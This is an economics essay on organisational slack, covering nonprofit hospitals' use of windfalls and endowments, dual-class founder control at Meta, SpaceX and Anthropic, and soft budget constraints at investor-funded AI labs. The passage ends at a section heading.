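The most useful evidence would be how labs respond to bad news. Managers who want profit should scale back their plans when expected returns fall, whereas the oil companies kept exploring. It would also help to know whether labs sell their existing capacity at prices that cover its full cost, whether leaders' pay depends on size or on returns, and whether a lab with easy access to money builds more than a rival with similar prospects and stricter investors. Share prices can help for listed companies, but Lie and Liu's results suggest caution. If a lab issues shares to pay for computing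 and its share price drops, investors may be reacting to overpriced shares rather than to a bad project.

Even a lab that built too much may have done so out of optimism rather than a desire for size. Its leaders may have sincerely put the chance of success at 20% when their investors put it at 10%. An optimist and an empire builder could build the same data centre, but only the optimist would be willing to pay for it with his own money.

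## What do nonprofits do with a surplus?

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to anyone who controls it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built his 1980 theory of nonprofits around this rule, which is called the non-distribution constraint. The rule applies to most private hospitals in the United States, to many universities and museums, and to the OpenAI Foundation. Shareholders could have claimed the money that the oil companies and lawsuit winners spent, but a nonprofit has no shareholders or other residual claimants, so its surplus stays in the organisation until someone there decides how to use it.

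### A rule that cuts both ways

Hansmann saw the rule as protection for customers who cannot judge what they are buying. Patients, for example, rarely know whether a hospital has enough nurses on the ward at night. An owner could dismiss a few nurses and pocket the savings, but a nonprofit's manager would not be allowed to keep the money. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer developed this argument in a 2001 model, in which nonprofit managers can turn a surplus only into perks, such as a nicer office, which they value less than cash.

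A nonprofit manager's weak interest in profit can protect patients, but it can also protect waste. Suppose the manager of a nonprofit hospital can take savings only as perks, and values a dollar of perks at 40 cents. Dismissing the night nurses would save $100,000 a year, but it would trouble the manager's conscience as much as losing $60,000. The perks would be worth only $40,000 to the manager, who therefore keeps the nurses. An owner with the same conscience would get the full $100,000, and so would dismiss them and come out $40,000 ahead. Now suppose the hospital overpays a supplier by $100,000 a year, and either manager would pay $60,000 to avoid the quarrel that ending the contract would cause. For the same reason, the owner ends the contract and the nonprofit's manager lets it run.

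Alchian and Kessel had made a similar point about electric utilities that had reached their permitted profit. A nonprofit is like a utility whose owners may take home nothing. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan 2000) uses this theory to predict that nonprofit hospitals should react less than for-profit ones when a group of patients becomes more profitable. Some patients bring in just enough profit to make attracting them worthwhile for an owner, but not for a nonprofit's manager.

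### What else might a nonprofit want?

The people who run nonprofits may care about more than comfort. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, review several theories of hospitals' goals. In Joseph Newhouse's 1970 model, a hospital aims to provide as much care, of as high a quality, as it can while breaking even, so it spends any surplus on more beds and better equipment. Quality also brings prestige to the doctors and managers, so they may raise it beyond what patients would choose to pay for. Newhouse's model closely resembles Baumol's model of the sales-maximising firm.

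Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch suggested in 1973 that doctors control hospitals in practice and run them to raise their own incomes. Burton Weisbrod thought some nonprofits were "for-profits in disguise" that received a tax break. Dranove proposed in 1988 that hospitals care about their patients as well as about profit. Such a hospital would charge less than it could, and raise its prices when it lost money.

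### Better care, but more waste?

American nonprofit hospitals seem to provide somewhat better care than for-profit ones. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) combines death rates, readmissions and patient surveys into an index of quality, on which the average hospital scores about zero and one unit is roughly one standard deviation. Nonprofits scored 0.08 and for-profit hospitals −0.29. Ownership may not be the cause, since the two groups may also differ in location and patients.

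Hospitals that change from nonprofit to for-profit allow a better comparison. According to *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025), for-profit hospitals spend less on emergency rooms and on patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Nonprofits near a hospital that converted had more emergency visits. Nonprofits may also protect their patients better when money is short. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that financial stress raised death rates among vulnerable patients at for-profit hospitals but not at nonprofit ones. The for-profit hospitals cut wages and medical investment.

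The prediction that nonprofits waste more has less support. *Costs of Care and Administration at For Profit and Other Hospitals* reports that administration made up 24.5% of costs in private nonprofit hospitals in 1994, compared with 34% in for-profit ones. But the gap is weak evidence about slack, because a hospital that pursues every unpaid bill will have high administrative costs even if its managers aren't idle.

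### California's windfall

In 1990, California created a programme that paid extra to hospitals with many poor patients. A hospital qualified if Medicaid and uninsured patients made up at least 25% of its costs. The next year, it received between $240 and $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. A hospital just below the threshold, with an average number of Medicaid patients, could gain about $3 million by admitting a few more. Treating uninsured patients helped a hospital qualify but brought no daily payment.

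Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Private hospitals pursued the newly profitable Medicaid patients. Public hospitals' share of these patients fell from 42% to 29% within five years, while their share of the uninsured rose from 38% to 48%. Nonprofits reacted as strongly as for-profit hospitals, contrary to the prediction. But this was not a demanding test, because with millions of dollars at stake, even a manager who valued a dollar of surplus at 40 cents would have pursued these patients.

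The payments were large, worth about 45% of the qualifying hospitals' earlier revenue. For every $100 from the programme, for-profit hospitals' net worth grew by about $100 and nonprofits' by about $85, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups mostly bought financial assets, and neither spent significantly more on running the hospital or on buildings and equipment. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones.

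Public hospitals kept none of the money, because local governments cut their subsidies by about $100 for every $100 the programme paid. Economists say a firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses. The governments that covered these hospitals' losses also took their gains, so the hospitals had little reason to compete for patients. There is also no evidence that the poor became healthier. Infant mortality did not fall more in areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals than it did elsewhere.

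Duggan's conclusion about altruism is a little too strong. A manager devoted to the poor might save part of a windfall in case the payments stopped, and the study ends too early to show whether the reserves later paid for care. But the study does show that a nonprofit can't be counted on to quickly spend extra money on the people it was meant to help.

### When investments rise and fall

Investment gains are a cleaner windfall, since a good year for a hospital's shares has nothing to do with its patients. A 2015 study by Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram, described in Tuck School of Business' *Handle With Care*, found that for each dollar of unexpected investment income, the average nonprofit hospital put an extra 10 cents into capital projects, rising to 30 cents over two years. Much of this went on movable equipment such as MRI and CT scanners.

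Newhouse's theory predicts this kind of purchase, but the scanners are poor evidence of waste because prestige is not the only possible motive. Nonprofit hospitals can't sell shares, so they may have to wait until they have the cash to buy a worthwhile scanner. The response was stronger at hospitals that seemed short of money, such as those with more debt. It was also no larger at nonprofit hospitals than at companies with shareholders.

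The 2008 stock market crash, by contrast, reduced hospitals' wealth. Dranove and colleagues compared nonprofit hospitals that had large investment losses with others that had small ones. Those with above-average losses lost about 10% of a year's operating costs. A hospital that already charges the most profitable price gains nothing by changing it after a loss, so one that raises its prices must have been charging less than it could. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that closes a money-losing service.

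| What hospitals could change after a loss | Average hospital | Leading hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | No clear change | Higher than the earlier trend implied |
| Cost per patient | No clear change | No clear change |
| Care that nobody pays for | No clear change | Possibly less |
| Services that tend to lose money | Fewer | Too uncertain to tell |

The services that lost money were trauma care, emergency psychiatry, and drug and alcohol treatment. Nonprofit hospitals in the sample typically offered a little over a third of these. An average investment loss lowered that share by about two percentage points, equivalent to one hospital in 17 closing one of the three services. The effect is small, but it is the only one in the table that stays statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

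The leading hospitals, less than 10% of the total, were nationally ranked or were the main teaching hospital of a medical school. Before the crash, those with riskier investments had earned more from them and had been lowering their prices compared with similar hospitals, but they stopped doing so afterwards. Hospitals with the most market power thus seem to have passed some of their gains to privately insured patients, or perhaps to the insurers. The estimate falls just short of statistical significance, so this result is less certain than the one about services.

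If endowments had let managers spend more than they needed to, a large investment loss might have forced them to economise. Costs per patient did not fall, which is weak evidence against slack. If a hospital loses investments that were worth 10% of its annual costs and earned 5% a year, its yearly income falls by only 0.5% of those costs. Managers could have made up for that with savings too small for the study to detect.

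Universities reacted more sharply than hospitals to investment losses. Dranove and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jeffrey Brown and co-authors, who found that losing investments worth 10% of a university's budget reduced its tenure-track staff by about 3% that year and 6% the next. Universities also cut support staff, but they did not raise tuition by unusual amounts. Harvard froze hiring while it still had 78% of its endowment, although one purpose of an endowment is to carry a university through bad years. Hospitals may have had less reason to cut back because they get most of their income from treating patients. Before the crash, their investment income was worth only 1.7% of their operating costs.

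### Does market power pay for charity?

A gain on investments differs from a rent from weak competition. Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, studied the link between competition and charity care directly. Some American courts had given weight to hospitals' nonprofit status in merger cases. One argument for this is that a nonprofit with less competition could use the extra profit to treat more people who can't pay.

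Capps and colleagues tested this using data on California hospitals from 2001 to 2011 and three measures of charity care. When competition fell, nonprofits were no more likely than for-profit hospitals to provide more charity care or offer more unprofitable services. This discouraging result is the closest evidence in the hospital literature on what an organisation with a mission does when sheltered from rivals.

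Some of the money may have gone into equipment or reserves, and some may have reached patients as better care or as lower prices than a for-profit hospital would have charged. But some could well have become slack, since even English public hospitals were better managed where they had more rivals.

### Money that stays in the bank

Other nonprofits hold far larger reserves than hospitals do. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) examined 8,727 American organisations between 1992 and 2001. The median arts organisation had enough cash and securities to cover 1.34 years of expenses, against 0.24 years for the median health organisation. Core and colleagues used each organisation's size, access to loans, variation in revenue, industry and state to estimate how large an endowment it needed, and counted anything above that as excess.

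Nonprofits usually kept their excess endowment. Of those that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62% were still there five years later, compared with 39% in an earlier study of companies with excess cash. Some nonprofits drew their endowments down while expanding, but those whose excess persisted showed no significant growth in programmes or in buildings and equipment over two years.

Organisations in the top quarter also devoted about 1.8 percentage points less of their spending to programmes, and paid their chief executives about 8% more. Hansmann suggested in 1990 that managers might build up an endowment to get a light workload and a secure job, which is very nearly the quiet life Hicks described. A large endowment also reduces managers' need to please donors, just as free cash flow lets a company's managers avoid asking investors for money. Unlike a company, a nonprofit has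 no practical way to give the money back.

These differences may have explanations other than bad management. The estimates of what each organisation needed explained only about 24% of the variation in endowments, so some of the "excess" may reflect needs that the estimates missed. Talented managers may also both raise more money and be paid more. But growth plans can't explain why so many organisations kept the money for years. Unusual caution might explain it, but that would still fit the quiet life hypothesis.

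More recently, nonprofit hospitals have built up their cash reserves without a matching rise in charity care, according to research by Derek Jenkins and Vivian Ho reported in Rice University's *Nonprofit hospitals use proceeds to boost cash reserves* (2023). Thin margins give managers a defensible reason to save. Fierce Healthcare's *Finicky investment markets threaten nonprofit hospitals' all-important liquidity buffer* reports that one group of nonprofit hospitals followed by the credit agency Fitch had an operating margin of 1.2% in 2024, while investment returns averaging 9.8% added enough cash to cover another 20 days of expenses.

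### Why doesn't charity care follow the money?

Hospitals with more money bought equipment and kept more of their unprofitable services, and universities with more money kept more academics. Charity care hardly changed when hospitals gained or lost money. Prestige explains part of this difference, since doctors and professors can take pride in a new scanner or a larger department. They also have a say in how nonprofits spend. Lewellen and colleagues found that nonprofit hospital boards often include doctors who work for the hospital, while for-profit boards had no employees other than executives. When hospitals became for-profit, they replaced doctors on their boards with business graduates. But prestige doesn't explain well why richer hospitals were more likely to keep services such as addiction treatment and emergency psychiatry, which bring them little prestige.

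Managers also gain little from providing more charity care. Lewellen and colleagues found that chief executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rose with profit, but not with charity care or the quality of treatment. The boards that set this pay are large and have weak incentives. Nonprofit hospital systems averaged about 20 directors, most of them unpaid, compared with nine at for-profit systems. The typical outside director at a for-profit system earned about $270,000 a year and held shares worth $594,000.

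The threat of a takeover does little to discipline nonprofit hospital managers. Both for-profit and nonprofit systems buy hospitals, and managers often lose their jobs afterwards. But nonprofits with poor finances were only half as likely to be acquired as similar for-profit hospitals, and providing little charity care or poor treatment did not make a takeover more likely. In many states, the attorney general must approve the sale of a nonprofit. Strict oversight of these sales accounted for more than half of the difference in takeover rates, and caused some struggling hospitals to close instead of being sold. The attorney general's job is to protect a hospital's mission, but this oversight may end up protecting its managers, much as takeover laws were meant to protect the managers of companies. Attorneys general also have few staff to supervise nonprofits more closely. A 2004 count found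 that over half the states had fewer than four people to oversee all their nonprofits.

Rules aimed at a specific abuse seem to work better. Babenko, Bennett and Sen (2021), in *Regulating CEO Pay*, studied a New York law that reduced chief executives' influence over their own pay. Using data on 14,765 nonprofits from 2009 to 2017, they found that pay fell by 2 to 3%. Executives did not work less, and their organisations attracted more donations and volunteers. So part of the earlier pay looks like slack, though the cut was only $4,000 to $6,000 for someone earning $200,000. The law did not require nonprofits to spend the savings on their missions.

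Tax rules come closer to doing that, because a hospital keeps its exemption only if it can show that it benefits its community. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* identifies the tax code as a major source of discipline for nonprofits. Some states also publish how much unpaid care each hospital provides. Dranove and colleagues suggest that this attention may have discouraged hospitals from cutting such care after the crash, when they were closing services that outsiders watched less closely. But the law requires hospitals to treat emergencies, which limits their control over unpaid care, so publicity may not explain much of this. In any case, publicity would mainly prevent cuts in bad years. A hospital that already provides enough charity care to keep its exemption has little reason to provide more when it gets richer.

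## Does founder control reduce slack or protect it?

A founder who still owns a large part of a company loses money personally when it wastes some, unlike someone who runs a nonprofit, and so has more reason than most managers to be careful. But many founders, including those of several leading AI companies, hold a much larger share of the votes than of the profits. They can stay in charge even if the other shareholders object, while those shareholders bear most of the losses from the founders' mistakes.

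### Votes without shares

Founders usually keep control through dual-class stock. In a typical arrangement, the shares sold to the public carry one vote each and the founder's shares carry ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 20 of them. The founder casts 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, but receives only 20% of the profits. The control wedge, the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the profits, is 51 percentage points. For a founder who owns a fraction s of the shares,

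share of votes = 10s ÷ (1 + 9s).

One share in eleven, about 9%, is therefore enough for half the votes. A founder who starts with 40% of the shares can sell three-quarters of them and still have a majority of the votes.

Suppose a founder wants the company to spend $100 million on a project that will never earn anything, and would personally pay $30 million to see it built. With 40% of the shares, the founder would lose $40 million and would drop the idea. With 20%, the founder would lose only $20 million and would go ahead. If every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would have 80% of the votes and could stop the project or replace the founder. If dual-class stock gives the founder most of the votes, they can only sell their shares.

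These arrangements have become common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports that 41% of the American operating companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average since 1980 is about 10%.

### Why investors might give up their votes

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in 2016, arguing that a founder may see value that others miss in a plan and be unable to prove it to investors. If the founder thinks a project that costs $100 million will be worth $200 million and investors think it will be worth $80 million, investors with votes would block it. If they give up their votes and the founder is right, they share in the gain. On this view, a founder who overrides shareholders' objections may still be working hard to increase the value of their shares.

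Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao made a similar argument in a 2012 model, which Adams and Ferreira summarise in their research survey, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026). A founder chooses between a project that shows its quality quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. Fear of losing control pushes the founder towards the quick project. Dual-class stock removes that fear, but it also lets an untalented founder shirk, so the model allows for the quiet life too.

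Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that the case for founder control weakens with time. A founder's special insight may fade as the industry changes, and founders tend to sell shares as they grow older, which reduces their own losses from bad decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed sunset clauses, under which a founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them.

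Dual-class stock might even make it easier for a founder to leave. To hand over an ordinary company, a controlling founder has to sell a large block of shares, and the founder and buyer may fail to agree on a price because the founder knows more about the company. Daniel Ferreira and two co-authors showed in 2015 that they have less to disagree about when the founder can transfer control and keep most of the shares.

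Adams and Ferreira found no sign that dual-class stock keeps chief executives in their jobs longer. In the ten years after a company went public, its first chief executive could expect to serve 6.2 years if it was a dual-class company and 6.5 if it was an ordinary one. Founders served about a year longer than other chief executives, but founders at dual-class companies did not serve noticeably longer than founders elsewhere.

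A 2025 study by Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman, which Adams and Ferreira also describe, followed 79 dual-class companies and similar single-class ones. Each year, about 7% of the dual-class companies and 8% of the single-class companies changed chief executive without being sold. But only 16% of the dual-class companies were eventually acquired, half the rate for single-class companies. Share prices rose when dual-class companies announced a new chief executive, but not when single-class companies did. Perhaps investors thought some of the departing chief executives at dual-class companies had stayed too long.

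Length of service is a poor measure of slack, though. A founder nobody can dismiss may work hard for 20 years, or waste a lot of money in three and then leave voluntarily.

### Where the money went

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied how 503 American dual-class companies used their money between 1995 and 2003. On average, the officers and directors (insiders) of these companies together held 67% of the votes and 39% of the rights to profits. The researchers divided the insiders' share of the votes by their share of the profits, so insiders with 60% of the votes and 30% of the profits would score 2.

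Companies with higher scores paid their chief executives more. Their share prices reacted worse to acquisition announcements, and they were less likely to abandon deals that investors disliked. Their large increases in investment added less to shareholders' wealth. Investors also valued extra cash in these companies less, presumably because they expected insiders to misuse some of it. These findings suggest high pay and empire building more than idleness, and they fit Jensen's warning about free cash flow.

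The effect on the value of cash was small. They estimate that an extra dollar is worth about four cents less at a company in the upper quarter of scores (2.3) than at one in the lower quarter (1.3), and the estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. All four effects were larger and clearer where insiders held more than half the votes.

A high score can mean that insiders have many votes or that they own few shares, and the study does not separate the two. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) separated them and found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. Adams and Ferreira point out that when *Extreme Governance* tried to correct for the fact that companies choose their own share structure, the link between value and insiders' claim on profits mostly survived, but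 the link between value and votes almost disappeared. The correction rests on doubtful assumptions, but it suggests that insiders' own stakes matter more reliably than their votes. The Swedish chief executives who paid their workers generously seem to fit this pattern, because they paid less when they had a larger claim on profits.

A large stake may also make an owner too cautious, because most of their wealth is in one company. A 2012 study of 142 American companies that switched to dual-class stock, often under founding families, found that many of the families then sold shares. Where insiders sold at least 2% of the company, profitability and investment rose compared with the industry, and the companies sold businesses outside their main line of work. These owners may have become bolder because they had less to lose, or they may have sold just when good opportunities appeared.

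Profitability is a better guide to slack than share prices, which also reflect investors' hopes. A 2020 review of American studies, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported that dual-class companies had lower valuations than ordinary ones but better operating performance than similar companies with one vote per share. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that founder control generally produces waste.

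### Good founders grow old

Some of the disagreement may come from mixing young companies with old ones. In a 2024 study, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. In the year they went public, the dual-class companies were worth 3.2 times the value of their assets, against 2.8 times for the others. The premium lasted about six years and then turned into a discount. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the premium at the start. The later discount mostly occurred in companies where the control wedge had widened, usually because insiders had sold shares.

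Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in 2019, using 920 dual-class companies over more than four decades. As these companies aged, their profit margins, labour productivity and innovation declined relative to other companies. This is the best evidence here that founder control ends up protecting slack, because it covers companies' performance as well as investors' opinions of them. When mature dual-class companies gave every share the same vote, their share prices rose by about 4%, while young companies that did so saw no gain. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had made this change by the end of the study.

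Companies choose when to change their share structure, so these price movements are not a clean test. Belgium provided a better test in the 1930s, when the stock exchange put asterisks beside the names of dual-class companies and parliament then abolished the structure. Shareholders in companies that had adopted it late lost heavily from the asterisks and gained from abolition. Shareholders in companies that had been dual-class from the start hardly reacted to the asterisks and lost slightly from abolition. But late adopters are not quite the same as old companies, and the results may be less certain than the study reports, because share prices tend to move together on such days.

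### Did the votes make the winners?

Dual-class technology companies have done well for investors who bought after the first day of trading. Ritter reports that dual-class technology companies going public between 1980 and 2024 beat the market by an average of 14 percentage points over three years, while single-class technology companies trailed it by 15 points. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed the market by 17 points and single-class companies by 26.

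These returns do not show that founders waste little. Suppose investors expect a founder to waste a tenth of the value of a company that would otherwise be worth $100 a share. They will pay only $90, and will earn a normal return if the founder wastes that much. High returns mean that a company did better than buyers had expected. The technology average also covers only 309 dual-class companies, so one company that beat the market by 1,000 points would raise the average by about three points.

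The companies that get these terms are also unusual. Founders can insist on keeping the votes when their company is promising and several investors are eager, but not when they badly need money. A 2022 study of nearly 6,000 American offerings found that dual-class companies controlled by founders rose from 3% of offerings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–19. Such terms were more common when private investors had more money to spend, and they spread among software and web companies after cloud computing reduced the capital those companies needed. The success of such companies may therefore explain why their founders kept the votes, rather than the other way round.

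Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that, before going public, the company asked its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate matters. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that new investors accepted the arrangement and still paid $83 a share in November 2026, above the $70 to $78 the company first suggested. If Anthropic prospers, it will count among the successful dual-class companies whether or not founder control helped.

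### Headsets and rockets

Meta is the best-known case of a founder spending shareholders' money on a plan that many of them disliked. In early 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares. These figures may be out of date, because a headline alongside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Meta has created a new class of stock, after Zuckerberg told directors that he might leave California. Meta's accounts show that Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost more than $80 billion between 2020 and 2025. Other shareholders bore most of this loss, but Zuckerberg's part was over $10 billion, which suggests that he saw the project as more than a hobby.

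In October 2022, after a steep fall in Meta's share price, its shareholder Altimeter Capital asked the company to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. Within weeks, Meta announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs, and it made further large cuts the following year. But the annual loss at Reality Labs grew from about $14 billion in 2022 to $16 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg seems to have removed ordinary slack while protecting a project he believed in. This was not a quiet life, but whether the spending was wasteful depends on what the devices eventually earn.

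SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, went public in June 2026. Adams and Ferreira report that Elon Musk has about 42% of the rights to its profits and more than 80% of the votes. The gap between his votes and his stake is large, but his stake is also large, so a dollar of waste at SpaceX costs him about three times as much as a dollar of waste at Meta costs Zuckerberg.

| Who controls the votes | Share of votes | Share of profits | Wedge, in points | Their loss from $100 of waste |
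|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | over 80% | 42% | over 38 | $42 |
| Zuckerberg at Meta, early 2025 | 61% | 13% | 48 | $13 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | at least 50.1%* | 9% | at least 41 | $9 |
| The same founders after giving away 80% of their shares | at least 50.1%* | 2% | at least 48 | $2 |

*Of the general vote, which elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors.

The Anthropic figures are estimates. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates that the founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, including options and similar claims.

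### Anthropic's five kinds of share

The founders' control of Anthropic does not depend on how many shares they own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
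| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that Class A holders' votes will generally not affect the result. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock, but their shares give them even less say.

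But no single founder has Zuckerberg's power. Unless most of the founders agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same way as the public's. The founders also can't choose most of the board by themselves, because the general vote fills three of the seven seats and the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, fills the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely.

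The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. This is a sort of sunset clause, but it depends on the founders' own choices and could take decades to take effect. The research on ageing companies suggests that investors would do better with a fixed date. But that research may be a poor guide to Anthropic, because the companies studied had no trust that chose most of their directors.

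*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. The freedom that lets founders refuse to rush out a model also lets them refuse to fix a badly run department.

### Giving away the shares and keeping the votes

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. Sataua reports that a founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering to retain a say in how the Class F share is used. If all seven kept only that minimum, they would control more than half the general vote with less than 0.2% of the profits.

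Suppose that delaying a risky model would reduce Anthropic's value by $1 billion, and that the founders would together give up $50 million of their own money to delay it. They own 9% of the company, so the delay would cost them $90 million, and they would release the model. After giving away 80% of their shares, as pledged, they would lose only $18 million, so they would wait. But the pledge would also reduce their losses from any other decision that lowered the company's value. If they would give up $50 million for a magnificent headquarters that reduced the company's value by $1 billion, they would reject it today and build it after the gift. They would then be in much the same position as the nonprofit hospital manager who keeps both the night nurses and the overpriced supplier.

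This assumes that the founders stop caring about the money once they have given it away. If they value a dollar for their chosen causes as much as a dollar of their own, the delay still costs them $90 million, so the pledge doesn't change their incentives. Founders who care more about their causes than about their own wealth might even push harder for profit, because a higher share price would give those causes more money.

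The founders' pledges have not widened the wedge yet. Canelakes reports that the founders may have to wait up to a year after the offering to transfer all their shares, though they could transfer some after about six months. The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Until they give the shares away, they remain entitled to about 9% of Anthropic's earnings, so they lose about 9% of any money it wastes.

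## Do AI labs that live on investors' money have slack?

Anthropic's founders bear about 9% of anything the company wastes, but this matters only if it has money to waste. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Both companies could still have slack, because managers can waste investors' money as easily as customers' money, and their losses don't show how much either could afford to spend differently.

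### Profit, rent and slack

A lab can have slack without making an accounting profit. Suppose it has $20 billion in revenue, spends $30 billion, and covers the difference with investors' money. If it could have done the same work for $27 billion, it has $3 billion of slack despite losing $10 billion.

A lab can also earn a rent while reporting losses, because accountants usually deduct the cost of training a model before the model earns anything. Suppose each model costs three times as much to train as the last, and a year later brings in 50% more than its own training cost, after running costs.

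| Year | Earned by last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | −45 |

The losses keep growing even though every model so far has paid for itself. If investors require a 20% return, the first model had to earn 12. It earned 15, which left a rent of 3. But in year 3 nobody knows whether the model that cost 90 will do as well, and if it fails, the lab will have lost more than it ever earned.

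### Why a funder pays twice

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to describe socialist firms. Their managers knew that the state would cover their losses, so they cared little about profit. Most explanations for these bailouts were political, such as the state's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cares only about money may also cover a firm's losses.

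Suppose a good project costs 10 and returns 15. A bad one also costs 10, but it is worth nothing unless the funder puts in another 10 to finish it, and then it returns 12. The funder can't tell them apart at the start. Once it has put 10 into a bad project, it loses 10 if it stops but only 8 if it pays again. It therefore pays again, even though it would have rejected the project at the start had it known the project was bad.

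The manager knew this would happen. Finishing a project brings the manager perks and a better reputation, while having it stopped halfway is worse than never starting, so a manager who expected the funder to stop wouldn't propose a bad one. But the funder can't credibly threaten to stop, because stopping would cost it 2. Lending still makes sense for the funder if four projects in five are good, because the average gain is then 2.4.

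Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the manager has private knowledge about the project, but they note that they could have assumed hidden effort at the start instead. A project might then be bad because its manager didn't work hard enough on it, and a manager who expected to be rescued could live a quiet life.

### What makes a funder stop

Staged funding can make it credible that a funder will refuse to finish a bad project. Suppose the funder pays 2 and then learns that the project is bad. Finishing it would cost another 18 and return 12, so the funder stops. Staging works only if problems show up early. If the funder learns nothing until 10 has been spent, finishing costs another 10 and returns 12, so the funder continues even if the money is paid in five instalments.

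Having a better use for the money has a similar effect. A funder that could get back 13 by putting the second 10 into another project would abandon the bad one, no matter how much it had already invested.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, spreading credit among more lenders can discourage bad projects by making rescues less profitable. The return on a rescued project depends partly on how closely the original lender supervises it. If that lender has run out of money, a second lender has to provide the next 10 and will want most of the proceeds, so the first lender gains little from careful supervision and does less of it. If the return then drops from 12 to 9, nobody will pay for the rescue, and managers with bad projects stop applying for funding.

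This discipline also discourages good projects that take a long time to become profitable. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on large banks, seemed less concerned with short-term returns than British and American ones. A lab with many impatient funders might therefore waste less but also give up research that would have paid off in ten years.

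### State firms and boom-time start-ups

Maskin (1996) described soft budgets as widespread in the centralised economies of Eastern Europe and much less common in the West. For example, Kornai and Ágnes Matits found in the accounts of Hungarian state firms that taxes took so much from profitable firms, and subsidies gave so much to unprofitable ones, that a firm's final profit had little to do with how well it had originally done.

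Comparisons between countries can't separate the effects of soft budgets from the other effects of socialism. Elisabetta Bertero and Laura Rondi offered a closer test in 2000, using Italian state-owned manufacturers. When the government became less willing to cover losses in the late 1980s, firms with heavy debts raised productivity and cut jobs. Debt had no such effect when the government covered losses more readily. The public hospitals in Duggan's study, whose losses local governments covered, were likewise under little pressure to compete.

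Venture capital is closer to the labs' situation. Investors in start-ups normally pay in stages, and Paul Gompers found in 1995 that the stages were shorter for firms with fewer physical assets to recover after a failure. Booms may weaken this discipline. In 2000, Gompers and Josh Lerner reported that when the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the funds paid roughly 7 to 21% more for stakes in start-ups, with no sign that the start-ups went on to do better. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in 2013 that start-ups first funded in busy years for venture investment were more likely to fail, but those that reached the stock market were worth more.

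That last result suggests that during a boom, investors fund riskier ideas as well as paying more for ordinary ones. None of these studies measured whether founders worked less or spent carelessly, so they are better evidence that money was easy to raise than that founders had slack.

### Anthropic's $104 billion loss

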